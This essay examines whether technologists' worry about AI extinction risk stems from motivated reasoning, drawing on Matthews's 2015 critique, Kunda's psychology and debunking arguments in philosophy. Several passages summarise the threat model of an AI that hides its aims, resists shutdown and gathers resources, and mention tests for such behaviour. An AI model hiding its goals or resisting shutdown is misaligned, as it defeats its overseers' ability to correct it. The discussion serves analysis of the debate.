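# Motivated reasoning and self-interest in technologists' concern about AI risk

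## The accusation and its background

Since at least 2015, critics have argued that people who work in technology worry about AI risk for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, made an early and widely shared version of the criticism in his article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (August 2015), written after he attended a conference on charity at Google's offices in Mountain View, California.

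The conference, Effective Altruism Global, ran from 31 July to 2 August. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of helping others. Matthews thought of its members mainly as people who paid for malaria nets and campaigned against cages for hens, but most of his conversations with attendees were about AI risk, he recalled in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), the essay in which he took back his dismissal of the subject. Several people told him in 2015 that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's summary, *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he called a panel on AI risk the "most hyped event" of the weekend. The speakers were Elon Musk, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of the Machine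 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

Matthews attributed this to the movement's membership, which he described as very white, very male and full of tech workers. He wrote that the movement's ideas increasingly reflected its members' "class position and interests". He admitted he might be overgeneralising, but wrote that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that the world most needs computer science research.

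### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruism had grown out of work on poverty. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started Giving What We Can, which asks people to give at least a tenth of their income to the charities that do the most good. Around the same time, two hedge-fund analysts founded GiveWell, which researches charities in depth and compares what they achieve for the money. Malaria nets did well in these comparisons. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* reports GiveWell's estimate that they save a life for about $5,500. Some members went further and began "earning to give", taking well-paid jobs to donate much of their salaries. Matthews had written about people who did this for global health charities, but he knew little about the rest of the movement before he went to Mountain View.

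A donor who ranks charities by lives saved per dollar has to decide whether to count people who have not been born yet, and including them changes the ranking a great deal. Matthews compared the number of past and future people in a passage that Boing Boing (2015) excerpted. About 108 billion people had lived by then. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be closer to 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion will make up 0.0036 percent of it.

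Bostrom's figures are far larger. According to Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), he estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² lives of a century each if people learn to travel between solar systems and run human minds on computers, and he argued that his conclusion holds even if that estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right. The expected number of lives a project saves is the chance that the estimate is right, times the lives at stake, times the amount by which the project lowers the probability of extinction. A project that lowers it by one part in a billion billion would therefore save an expected 10⁻² × 10⁵² × 10⁻¹⁸ = 10³² lives, far more than any number of malaria nets could save.

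When Matthews raised doubts, attendees told him that even a very small likelihood of reducing AI risk "still trumps global poverty". Matt Ball's *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reproduces the exchange. Matthews replied that the same logic could defend almost anything. That is a fair objection to the arithmetic, but it applies less to people who think the danger is large and near. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years was above 10 percent, a risk that would matter even without counting 10⁵² future people.

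The sum gives a reason to care about extinction in general, from asteroids or pandemics as much as from software. For AI in particular the movement relied on an argument that goes back to Bostrom. Richard Seymour, who does not accept it, gives a usable summary in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). A machine can become very capable without acquiring good aims, and training may leave it with an aim that nobody intended. Such a machine would have reason to hide the aim, to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, since all of these help with almost any goal. (Seymour's objection is that a language model has no goals in the sense the argument needs, only regularities that researchers find it handy to describe as goals.)

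By the summer of 2015, AI risk had become a respectable topic. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the year before, and remarks by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had the media "buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). The same article cited a survey in which the most-cited AI scientists strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs within the century. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers* (2015) quoted Bill Gates, alongside Hawking and Musk, as saying he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

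In a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, *Figure/Ground Illusions*, the blogger Scott Alexander checked Matthews's impression that AI had taken over the movement against the numbers he could find. Of roughly thirty events on the conference programme, one was explicitly about AI and two more were about threats to human survival in general. In a survey of 813 effective altruists, 77 had donated to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Alexander thought even this survey exaggerated the interest in AI, because websites concerned with AI had done the most to publicise it. Carl Shulman added in a comment that Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, had given $1 million to a research programme on AI risk and $25 million to GiveDirectly, which hands cash to poor households.

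These figures don't quite refute Matthews. A programme lists talks but not informal conversations, and another commenter pointed out that "taking over" describes a trend, which one year's survey can't show. Alexander suspected that the trend ran the other way. He wrote that people worried about extinction had helped to start the movement and had probably been shrinking as a share of it since about 2010, though he conceded that he had no good statistics. A poverty movement's slow drift towards its members' own trade would look like temptation, but if people who already feared extinction helped to found the movement, their presence in 2015 needs no such explanation.

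### The "convenient" fit

The suspicion also came from people close to the movement. Early in 2017 Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, asked on social media what people would change about effective altruism and invited anonymous answers. On 7 February he posted paraphrased versions of many replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site. One respondent found it "convenient" that computers turned out to be among humanity's biggest problems, and that a movement popular in Silicon Valley recommended comfortable jobs there, with some of the pay going to AI risk groups. If potato farming had been the trendy job, the respondent joked, some effective altruists would be warning about "the growing threat of tubers".

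The respondent was sympathetic to the movement but not a member, and granted that the arguments for taking AI risk seriously were not obviously wrong. Still, the respondent thought it worth examining how the community's agenda had come to match its hobbies so closely. The comment states the accusation very well, but it is weak evidence of how effective altruists think, because Bensinger could not verify who most of his respondents were and had reworded what they sent him.

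Matthews and the anonymous respondent together suggest three motives. The first appears in Matthews's line about computer science majors. If the fate of humanity depends on a technical problem in software, programmers are the people who can solve it, and a programmer may enjoy that thought.

Another concerns careers and money. Someone with a large technology salary who wants to do good may worry that this means leaving the job, and earning to give removes that worry. Bensinger objected that the comment had conflated two questions. He said believing in earning to give might be self-serving, but whether believing in AI risk is self-serving is a separate question, since a programmer can donate the money to buy malaria nets instead.

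The remaining motive is the wish for meaning and status. The anonymous respondent complained of "hero-of-the-story biases", which would make it appealing to believe that one belongs to a small group who saw the danger early and will save everybody else. The science writer Philip Ball makes a harsher version of the point in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). He argues that technology companies cultivated a myth of super-smart men who build things the rest of us can't comprehend, and that they now seem to believe it themselves, which leads them to see AI as dangerous precisely because their special genius produced it.

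Defenders reply that people also have motives for dismissing AI risk, such as an income from building AI or a reluctance to be seen believing something strange. Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the 2015 conference, had already written that the impulse to throw out calculations about human extinction came mostly from a desire to avoid a weird conclusion. Ryan Carey quoted the passage in *A response to Matthews on AI risk* (2015).

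### Four accusations that run together

The people under suspicion have changed since 2015, when Matthews was writing about donors and programmers, few of whom had an AI product to sell. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Many commentators thought it was, or at least that it worked like one, since Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were both anticipating enormous public share offerings. The media scholar Michael Serazio argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that such warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not", because investors want to hear that a technology is powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation.

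That last phrase takes in at least two accusations that need separating, and critics often mix in two more.

The bluntest version of the accusation is that technologists lie about AI risk for gain. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Bryan Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture here means frightening governments into adopting rules that large companies can comply with but small rivals can't. Alexander, who thinks all these theories are false, lists other versions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), including that companies talk up the danger to advertise their product, or to distract from harms AI is already causing. All of these versions require someone to say things they don't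 believe, or at least not to care whether they are true, so evidence of sincerity counts heavily against them.

Sincerity does not rebut the charge of unconscious bias. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe "all they say in good faith", but he objects that the belief serves their interests. He argues that it makes their own work look supremely important and gives them a reason to carry on, because worse people will build the technology if conscientious people don't. Psychologists call the general habit motivated reasoning, which is searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Critics who are angry with a particular person tend to raise both bias and dishonesty. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did so in an attack on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief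 scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun wrote that Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a superiority complex and was "deluded". These two charges call for different evidence, because an honest person can be deluded.

A selection effect is a pattern in a group's beliefs that comes from who joins or speaks, and it can arise without anyone reasoning badly. Matthews partly made this accusation when he traced "the AI obsession" to the movement's "very real demographic problem", although he also wrote of "intellectual blinders", which is a charge of bias. Bensinger gave a small, clear example of a selection effect when he warned readers about his own collection of comments. He worked at MIRI and had first asked the question on his Facebook page, so the answers came disproportionately from people who already worried about global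 catastrophes. It would be a mistake to take those answers for the opinion of effective altruists at large, even though nobody had changed their mind to please him. The same caution applies to opinions heard at a conference at Google.

Some critics accuse the worriers of ignorance rather than self-interest. In 2017, after Musk called for regulation of AI, the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks said that people who issue such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", as Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reported. This conflicts with Matthews's complaint that the worriers were computer scientists flattering their own field, and Carey had already complained that people concerned about AI risk lose either way. Brooks's description is also less accurate now. Coxon and Hubinger built AI for a living, and Geoffrey Hinton, who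 left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, won a Nobel prize for work that made the technology possible. Philip Ball instead questions whether making a technology qualifies anyone to say what it will do to the world.

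## How motivated reasoning works and how far it affects experts

The claim that programmers believe in AI risk because the belief suits them is psychological, and psychologists have studied such claims for decades. A common starting point is Ziva Kunda's 1990 review article, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, in which she tried to explain why people so often reach the conclusions they want but can't believe whatever they please.

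On her account, the process begins when a person wants a question to have a particular answer. They try to be rational, and look for a case for that answer that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules of reasoning that support it, and sometimes combine what they find into a new theory. Because they want that answer, they recall only part of what they know. They don't notice this, or realise that wanting a different answer might have led them to an equally good case for the opposite conclusion. If they can build a case that looks sound, they accept the conclusion and feel that they have been objective, but if they can't, they give it up.

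For example, a student who hopes to do well may remember more successes than failures, and then think of reasons why someone with their personality is likely to succeed.

The rules that people apply can shift in the same way. Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope in which people read about a hit-and-run accident. A witness says the cab was green, and readers learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cabs are. People usually ignore the second number. When the experimenters asked them to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, they used it, and if green cabs were rare they gave a much lower chance that the cab was green. (In this case the motive improved their reasoning, since the number does matter.)

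### What the experiments found

For years critics could explain most of this research without mentioning motives. A smoker who doubts a report on the dangers of smoking may already have believed that smoking was fairly safe. Kunda tried to rule out this explanation in a 1987 experiment in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine, but she found no such difference among them. Even among women, the difference appeared only when the article described serious risks, which gave the heavy consumers something to lose if it was true.

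A 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gives a sense of how far a motive can shift someone's opinion. They induced people to describe boring tasks as "very enjoyable" and "a lot of fun", then asked what they really thought, on a scale from −5 to 5. The average answer was 1.35, against a starting point of about −0.45, but still far short of the praise they had given. Kunda suggests that people don't like to think they have done something foolish, so they persuade themselves that the tasks weren't so bad, but their memory of the tasks limits how far their opinion shifts.

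This second kind of evidence is weaker than it once seemed. Kunda called research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, the most extensive evidence that wishes bias reasoning. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, discuss an attempt by 39 laboratories to repeat a standard dissonance experiment with 4,898 people. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicted that those who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than those who didn't, but the replication failed to find this difference.

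The caffeine result has held up better. *Self-Affirmation Reduces Biased Processing of Health-Risk Information*, a 1998 experiment with 66 female students, used evidence for and against a link between caffeine and a breast disease. Heavy caffeine users judged the evidence more openly if they had first recalled their own acts of kindness. Those memories contained no information about caffeine, so the users' original resistance probably came at least partly from protecting their self-image.

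Kunda admitted that the evidence for her mechanism, a biased search through memory, was mostly indirect, and researchers still disagree about the basics. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, list three open questions: what triggers motivated reasoning, which mental processes produce it, and how to tell it apart from other causes of the same bias. They think the best guide to what triggers it is how central a belief is to a person's identity, though they want more research. If they are right, critics of AI risk claims who look only at salaries may overlook a stronger source of bias.

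### Lawyers, negotiators and scientists

Kunda's account gives some reason to fear that expertise makes motivated reasoning worse, because experts know more facts and rules that they can use selectively. In a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't. Both sides raised reasonable objections, such as small samples or missing controls, but mainly against the study whose result they disliked. However, the experimenters had supplied these criticisms. Before seeing them, people on both sides had shifted their views towards the findings of whichever study they had just read. Someone with scientific training could think of such criticisms without being given them.

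Extra information can also make self-serving bias worse. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) ran negotiations in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Giving the negotiators more background on the dispute made their ideas of a fair outcome more self-serving.

The best-known measurements come from a series of experiments on lawsuits. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 MBA students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Each student read 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, with a reward for guessing well. Each pair then had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. The results counted towards the students' grades. The judge had awarded $30,560.

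In the 26 pairs who negotiated without further help, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783, about 70 percent of the award, and 35 percent of the pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. The gap in these pairs was $4,676, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only 4 percent failed to settle. In the team's earlier experiments, simply warning people about the bias had made no difference. People expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. This is an instance of the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself.

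The experimenters assigned the sides at random, so a student playing the plaintiff had not chosen that side out of belief in its case. Real lawyers also tend to overrate their clients' chances, but they choose which side to work for, and some may choose the side they already believe in.

Settlement rates also depend on when people learn their role. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated an earlier version of the experiment, in which some participants knew their role before they read the file and others found out afterwards. Those who knew beforehand settled less often, as in the original, though the effect was substantially smaller. This fits the explanation in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) that the bias comes from weighing information selectively. The smaller effect also suggests that the first experiments made the problem look bigger than it is.

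MBA students are not seasoned professionals, but Babcock and Loewenstein also report a field study in Pennsylvania in which negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards showed a similar bias about what was fair. Stark and Milyavsky, who tested 468 law students, write that earlier research had found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness in practising lawyers as well as students.

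*Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or a student. Their judgements leaned towards their own side, even though they had been told to be fair and objective. As for scientists, Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people judge evidence, says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that experts at least sometimes assess findings by whether they would like them to be true.

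All these people knew which answer they had reason to prefer, and most were working from the same documents as their opponents. The bias was large enough to make a negotiation fail, but it did not stop them from taking the evidence into account.

### A critique from inside effective altruism

In 2021 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, an effective altruism organisation, accused the movement itself of motivated reasoning in a post on its discussion forum. The post retells the story of a consultant who, in the 1990s, analysed the cost-effectiveness of a new medical device for the start-up developing it. The company never applied any pressure, but it paid well and provided trips to nice places. About ten years after the relationship ended, the consultant reread the published article and saw that almost every choice slightly favoured the device. The consultant had felt objective at the time,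 and the peer reviewers noticed nothing because each estimate was reasonable by itself.

Small biases compound when an analyst multiplies estimates together. If ten factors are each 10 percent too high, the result is about 2.6 times what it should be. The story is one person's recollection, so it isn't evidence of how common such shading is, but it illustrates how Kunda's process could go unnoticed by both the person doing it and the people paid to check.

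The researcher thought two conditions made this sort of bias worse. One is a strong ideological reason to favour an answer before looking, which is common in modelling the effects of lockdowns and rare in pure mathematics. The other is poor feedback together with weak incentives to be right. A salesperson soon finds out whether a pitch works, but a brand consultant may never know if their work succeeded. The researcher judged that effective altruism did badly on both counts, but admitted leaving out points in its favour, such as its habit of open and vigorous debate.

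One reader doubted that the movement had any ideological answer to protect, since its members win status by arguing well against popular views. The researcher replied by naming some personal biases, including a wish to believe that one can predictably do a lot of good and, to a lesser extent, a tendency to think that doing good comes from things the researcher and friends were already good at, such as "cleverness, making money". Matthews had described nearly the same thing as this second bias in the computer scientists at Google.

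The post discusses selection separately, with an example from cryptocurrency. A friend in the business had remarked that almost every start-up entering it makes sense only if bitcoin will rise at least fivefold. Suppose a hundred people estimate bitcoin's future price and their errors cancel out on average, so that a poll of all hundred would give a fair answer. Only the most optimistic will found companies, and they are also the people who will talk about bitcoin in public. An outsider therefore hears an inflated estimate, even though nobody has reasoned dishonestly or wishfully. Similarly, the people who explain why work at effective altruist organisations is so valuable are mostly people who chose to work at them.

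However, a movement with an odd membership won't necessarily reach odd conclusions. If nearly all its leaders shared a star sign, that would be no cause for concern, because star signs have no known connection with which causes people favour. Similarly, the many tech workers at the conference support Matthews's complaint only if working in technology makes people more likely to accept the case for AI risk. That is plausible, but it can't be established by counting how many tech workers attended.

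The most serious objection in the comments concerned measurement. The researcher found it suspicious that effective altruists had largely stopped making explicit cost-effectiveness estimates outside global health, since reasoning without numbers is harder to check. A commenter answered that questions about the long-term future are harder to model than questions about global poverty. The researcher replied that medicine is less suited to experiment than physics, yet a doctor's intuition is no substitute for a drug trial. The commenter objected that nobody can run a randomised trial of an arms race or of whether advanced AI leads to extinction, and that a model of such things would mostly put gut feelings into numbers. The commenter offered to bet at 100 to 1 that the researcher couldn't produce a satisfactory model of even one career decision in 1,000 hours of work.

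The commenter has the stronger argument on whether missing numbers are a sign of bias, since a subject can be hard to measure without anyone having made it so. But whatever the reason for the poor feedback, a biased estimate of extinction risk will survive just as long.

Another comment gives a counterexample. Someone at Open Philanthropy wrote that, whenever they investigated an AI project, they found it nearly as likely to do harm as good, and so ended up funding almost nothing except ways to build up knowledge and talent. A funder who wanted to believe in AI projects would hardly have kept reaching that answer. The researcher conceded that other people in the field were probably more optimistic, and also that the post's own examples were a biased sample. They showed that some motivated reasoning went on in the movement, the researcher thought, but not that it was common. (The post also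 proposed checking whether the movement's errors lean in one direction.)

### AI risk in 2015 and in 2026

In 2015 AI risk met both of the researcher's conditions. Many of the people at the Google conference already believed that a clever person with a good salary could do an enormous amount of good, and AI risk seemed to need clever people and money. There was also hardly any feedback. Bostrom's calculation depends on how much a project lowers the probability of extinction, and someone who overestimated that figure a thousandfold had no way of finding out. Nor could anyone usefully test whether a machine would hide its aims or resist being switched off, because no machine was capable enough. These conditions made bias possible but don't show that it occurred, and people who were confident that AI was harmless had just as little feedback to correct them.

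The movement's love of argument may have helped a little. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their views to others thought more carefully and made fewer errors, but only if they expected this before they saw the evidence. The participants also had no stake in the answer, so the results are a poor guide to how people reason after they have given money to a cause or told their friends about it.

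By 2026 the feedback was much better. Researchers can test working systems for hidden aims and for resistance to being switched off. Anyone who made a definite forecast in 2015 about AI's abilities can compare it with eleven years of results. The last step of the argument, from a badly behaved machine to human extinction, still can't be tested this way. Hubinger, for example, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would not prove him wrong, and nobody would be left to check his estimate if extinction happened.

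People probably have stronger reasons to favour a particular answer about AI risk than they did a decade ago. A donor in 2015 could easily switch back to malaria nets. In 2026 many people have spent their whole careers on AI risk, and others hold shares in companies that build AI. Long practice in arguing one side may itself bias people. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by stressing how much it can help the business. Those reasons are still fresh in her mind when she must report on whether the business will survive. People who have spent a decade warning about AI, or ridiculing the warnings, are in a similar position.

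More evidence also gives a motivated person more to choose from. In one of the studies Kunda describes, people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date, and liked that person better than the other two. In another, men who learned little about a woman beyond her tastes in food and colours didn't like her more when they expected to date her, presumably because they had nothing to base a favourable opinion on. With hundreds of experiments on AI systems to pick from, a worried reader and a dismissive one can each find credible support for their view. But each can now ask the other to explain particular results, which they couldn't do in 2015.

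Selection has also changed. The cryptocurrency example suggests that people who work at AI companies will expect more from AI than equally well-informed people elsewhere, because those who expect little from it look for other jobs. But people who think it too dangerous to build also stay away, or leave, as Coxon did. As a result, the opinions that remain at a company like Anthropic may overstate how powerful AI will become and understate how many informed people think nobody should be building it.

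## What a suspect motive shows about whether a belief is true

Even if the critics are right that many programmers believe in AI risk because the belief makes programmers important, AI could still be dangerous. Programmers' motives for warning about AI don't affect whether it could wipe out humanity. But those motives do matter to anyone who hasn't worked through the arguments and is relying on the word of people who have.

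### The debunking argument

Philosophers call an argument that attacks a belief through its cause a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. Causal premise: a certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
2. Epistemic premise: that process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

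Someone who learns that they formed a belief by flipping a coin can't reasonably keep it, because the coin has no connection to the truth. Self-interest and vanity can likewise produce beliefs that have little connection to the truth. Kahane describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo give an example in which both premises clearly hold. You believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learn that you have a virus that makes its victims believe this. You would hold the belief whether or not it was true, so you should give it up.

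The AI risk version of the argument would be that programmers believe AI could end humanity because they want their skills to matter, that this wish would have led them to the belief even if AI were harmless, and that their belief is therefore unjustified. Matthews's remark about computer science majors suggests a similar argument, though he never stated it this formally.

The argument is easy to confuse with the genetic fallacy, which treats the origin of a belief as proof that the belief is false. Kahane's example is the medical speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the diagnosis is right, it doesn't by itself cast doubt on what Marx wrote. Anyone who wants to reject his claims has to find flaws in the reasons he gave for them. Kahane complains that writers in parts of the humanities and social sciences often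 make a surprising guess about where a view came from, treat the guess as established, and then declare the view discredited.

A debunking argument avoids the fallacy because it concludes only that someone's belief is unjustified and because it requires evidence for both premises.

### Do the premises hold for AI risk?

The causal premise requires more than a cause unrelated to the belief's truth, because every belief has some causes like that. If Einstein had been a better musician, Kahane suggests, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, and this is no objection to relativity. An off-track cause debunks a belief only if it excludes any influence that would have tracked the truth. Marx's illness wouldn't debunk his belief if it merely drew his attention to something he had independent reason to believe.

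Many programmers probably heard about AI risk through work or friends. That explains why they considered whether AI is dangerous when an equally clever nurse did not, but not why they concluded that it is.

Kunda's research also makes it unlikely that a wish alone could produce a belief, since even a motivated person needs a plausible case for it. If motives affect beliefs about AI in this way, they may have raised a programmer's estimate of the danger without creating the whole belief. Kahane similarly says that when evolution only partly explains a moral belief, the belief loses justification in proportion to evolution's influence.

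*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* adds that a list of a belief's causes can leave out the good reasons that helped produce it. An account of a competent mathematician's beliefs would be misleading if it mentioned her upbringing and brain but not her ability to see that a proof works.

However, critics can use Kunda too, because she thinks the search for reasons is itself biased. Kahane distinguishes between two people who come to a belief for a bad reason. One later finds good reasons, which then sustain the belief, while the other's later reasons are also motivated. Both can give the same argument for AI risk, and both will feel they have been objective. This makes the causal premise very hard to establish or rule out for any particular programmer.

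The epistemic premise is partly right. Programmers would like their skills to matter whether or not AI is dangerous, so the wish isn't evidence about AI. But the critics must also claim that the wish would have produced this belief regardless of the evidence. A programmer who wants to be important could just as well believe that AI will cure every disease. The job that gives programmers this motive also gives them some knowledge of how software fails, which is relevant to whether AI is dangerous. So the wish may well have pushed people towards believing in AI risk, but it's much less clear that they would have believed in it against the evidence.

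### The arguments and the people who make them

Even if both premises hold, the result is purely negative, as Kahane stresses. If a programmer has no justification for believing that AI is dangerous, that doesn't give anyone a justification for believing that it's safe. It is also possible to debunk both sides of a dispute, which leaves the question as open as before.

He therefore thinks that anyone who uses this kind of argument should first check that a similar influence hasn't shaped their own view. The philosopher Peter Singer, for instance, suggests that people may oppose voluntary euthanasia because they grew up in a society long dominated by Christianity. Nietzsche would have regarded Singer's own utilitarianism as a remnant of Christianity too.

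Derek Parfit thought that explaining an attitude by evolution neither supports nor undermines the claim that it is justified, with one exception. Such an explanation defeats the claim that an attitude must be justified because we all share it. On this view, a suspect motive would weaken the appeal to how many technologists are worried. It would not weaken the argument that a machine might hide its aims and resist being switched off, because anyone can check that argument.

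Kahane thinks Parfit's position is too weak, because reasons eventually run out and people then fall back on intuition. If a debunking explanation discredits the intuition too, the belief may have nothing to support it. Kahane is writing about ethics, but a similar problem arises in the debate about AI. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction depends heavily on personal judgement, and a listener who can't retrace that judgement has to trust him. A suspect motive weakens an estimate like this more than it weakens an argument that anyone can check.

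Selection effects also weaken arguments from agreement among specialists. Kahane repeats an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Most philosophers think that hedonism, roughly the view that only pleasure is good for us, fails because of the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give its user any pleasant experience. Many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, but few of them become philosophers. Researchers who specialise in AI risk may likewise agree with each other partly because people who find the arguments unconvincing are less likely to enter the field.

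A suspect motive matters to some extent even when anyone can check the arguments, because somebody has chosen which ones to present. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will look for experts who support her side. The juror may discount what the experts say even if they are all honest and impartial. Likewise, someone who hears only from worried researchers could check each of their arguments, find no mistake, and still get a false picture because of what they left out. The remedy is to hear from the other side as well, and researching the speakers' motives can't replace that.

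### When an influence should worry the believer

A programmer who reads Matthews may wonder whether self-interest influenced their own belief about AI risk. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, considers when discovering such an influence should change someone's mind.

She begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those whose truth depends on the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, since having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

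Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as anything that has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Everyone has such influences on nearly everything they believe, so they can't all be grounds for giving a belief up. But some clearly are, and she uses an invented experiment to show the difference.

You watch a short video, then read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and become convinced that they do. Later the experimenters tell you that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to read the data this way, but they can't say which half you were in. It wouldn't help to reply that pet therapy obviously works, so you must have escaped the priming. The experimenters can't completely rule out that they were primed too, but they have no particular reason to suspect it, whereas there is a 50 percent chance that you were.

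Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule that people must revise a belief unless they can independently show that they are reliable. Nobody can independently show that all of their own thinking is reliable, so that rule would leave us believing almost nothing.

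On her account, Cohen probably should have lost some confidence. He had always thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers. Since their graduates disagreed, at least one group was mistaken, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard's. If he had known that Harvard's professors were unusually charismatic and Oxford's were dull, he could have worried less, because Harvard's students would then have been more likely to accept a mistaken view from their teachers.

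By the same reasoning, a programmer can't answer Matthews by saying that AI really is dangerous and vanity happened to lead to the right belief. Experiments showing that people lean towards answers they have a stake in give some independent reason for doubt, beyond the mere possibility of error. But they're much less specific than a letter saying there is a 50 percent chance that the reader was primed. It would help to know what people with the same information and nothing to gain have concluded. If they mostly agree with the programmer, there is less reason to doubt the belief.

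It's also harder to make a correction than to see that one is needed. As Vavova points out, people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them. A programmer at an AI company may want to feel important, which could lead them to overestimate the risk from AI, but may also want to keep building AI with a clear conscience, which could lead them to underestimate it.

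### Who gets to call whom biased

Outsiders instead have to decide how much to trust what programmers tell them. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which you are at a music contest and think Kirsten played significantly better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father.

You can reasonably give Aksel's father's opinion less weight without committing the genetic fallacy. His opinion was useful to you only as a sign of how well Aksel played, and a father might well have praised his son however the performance went. But it would be a fallacy to conclude that Aksel played badly.

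But few disputes are as easy as this one. Ballantyne argues that we seldom have good grounds to dismiss people who disagree with us as biased, and he examines four ways of trying to do so.

The crudest way to argue that a well-informed opponent is biased is to assume that you are right and conclude that only bias could explain their disagreement. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss any opponent. It's more respectable to cite evidence so strong that only a biased person could reject it, as with members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of the Earth from space. Most disputes that people care about, including the one over AI risk, lack such evidence.

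Another way is to claim that one is unbiased, so the bias must lie with the other side. The philosopher Richard Fumerton says he does this. He believes he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, and admits that saying so risks making him sound like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne compares someone in this position to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet, where lack of oxygen can ruin a person's judgement while they still feel sane. In one early experiment, two scientists sat in a low-pressure chamber until they were blue and could barely stand, yet a note written when onlookers let the air back in was indignant. The pilot can't discover the problem by thinking hard, and needs an oxygen detector.

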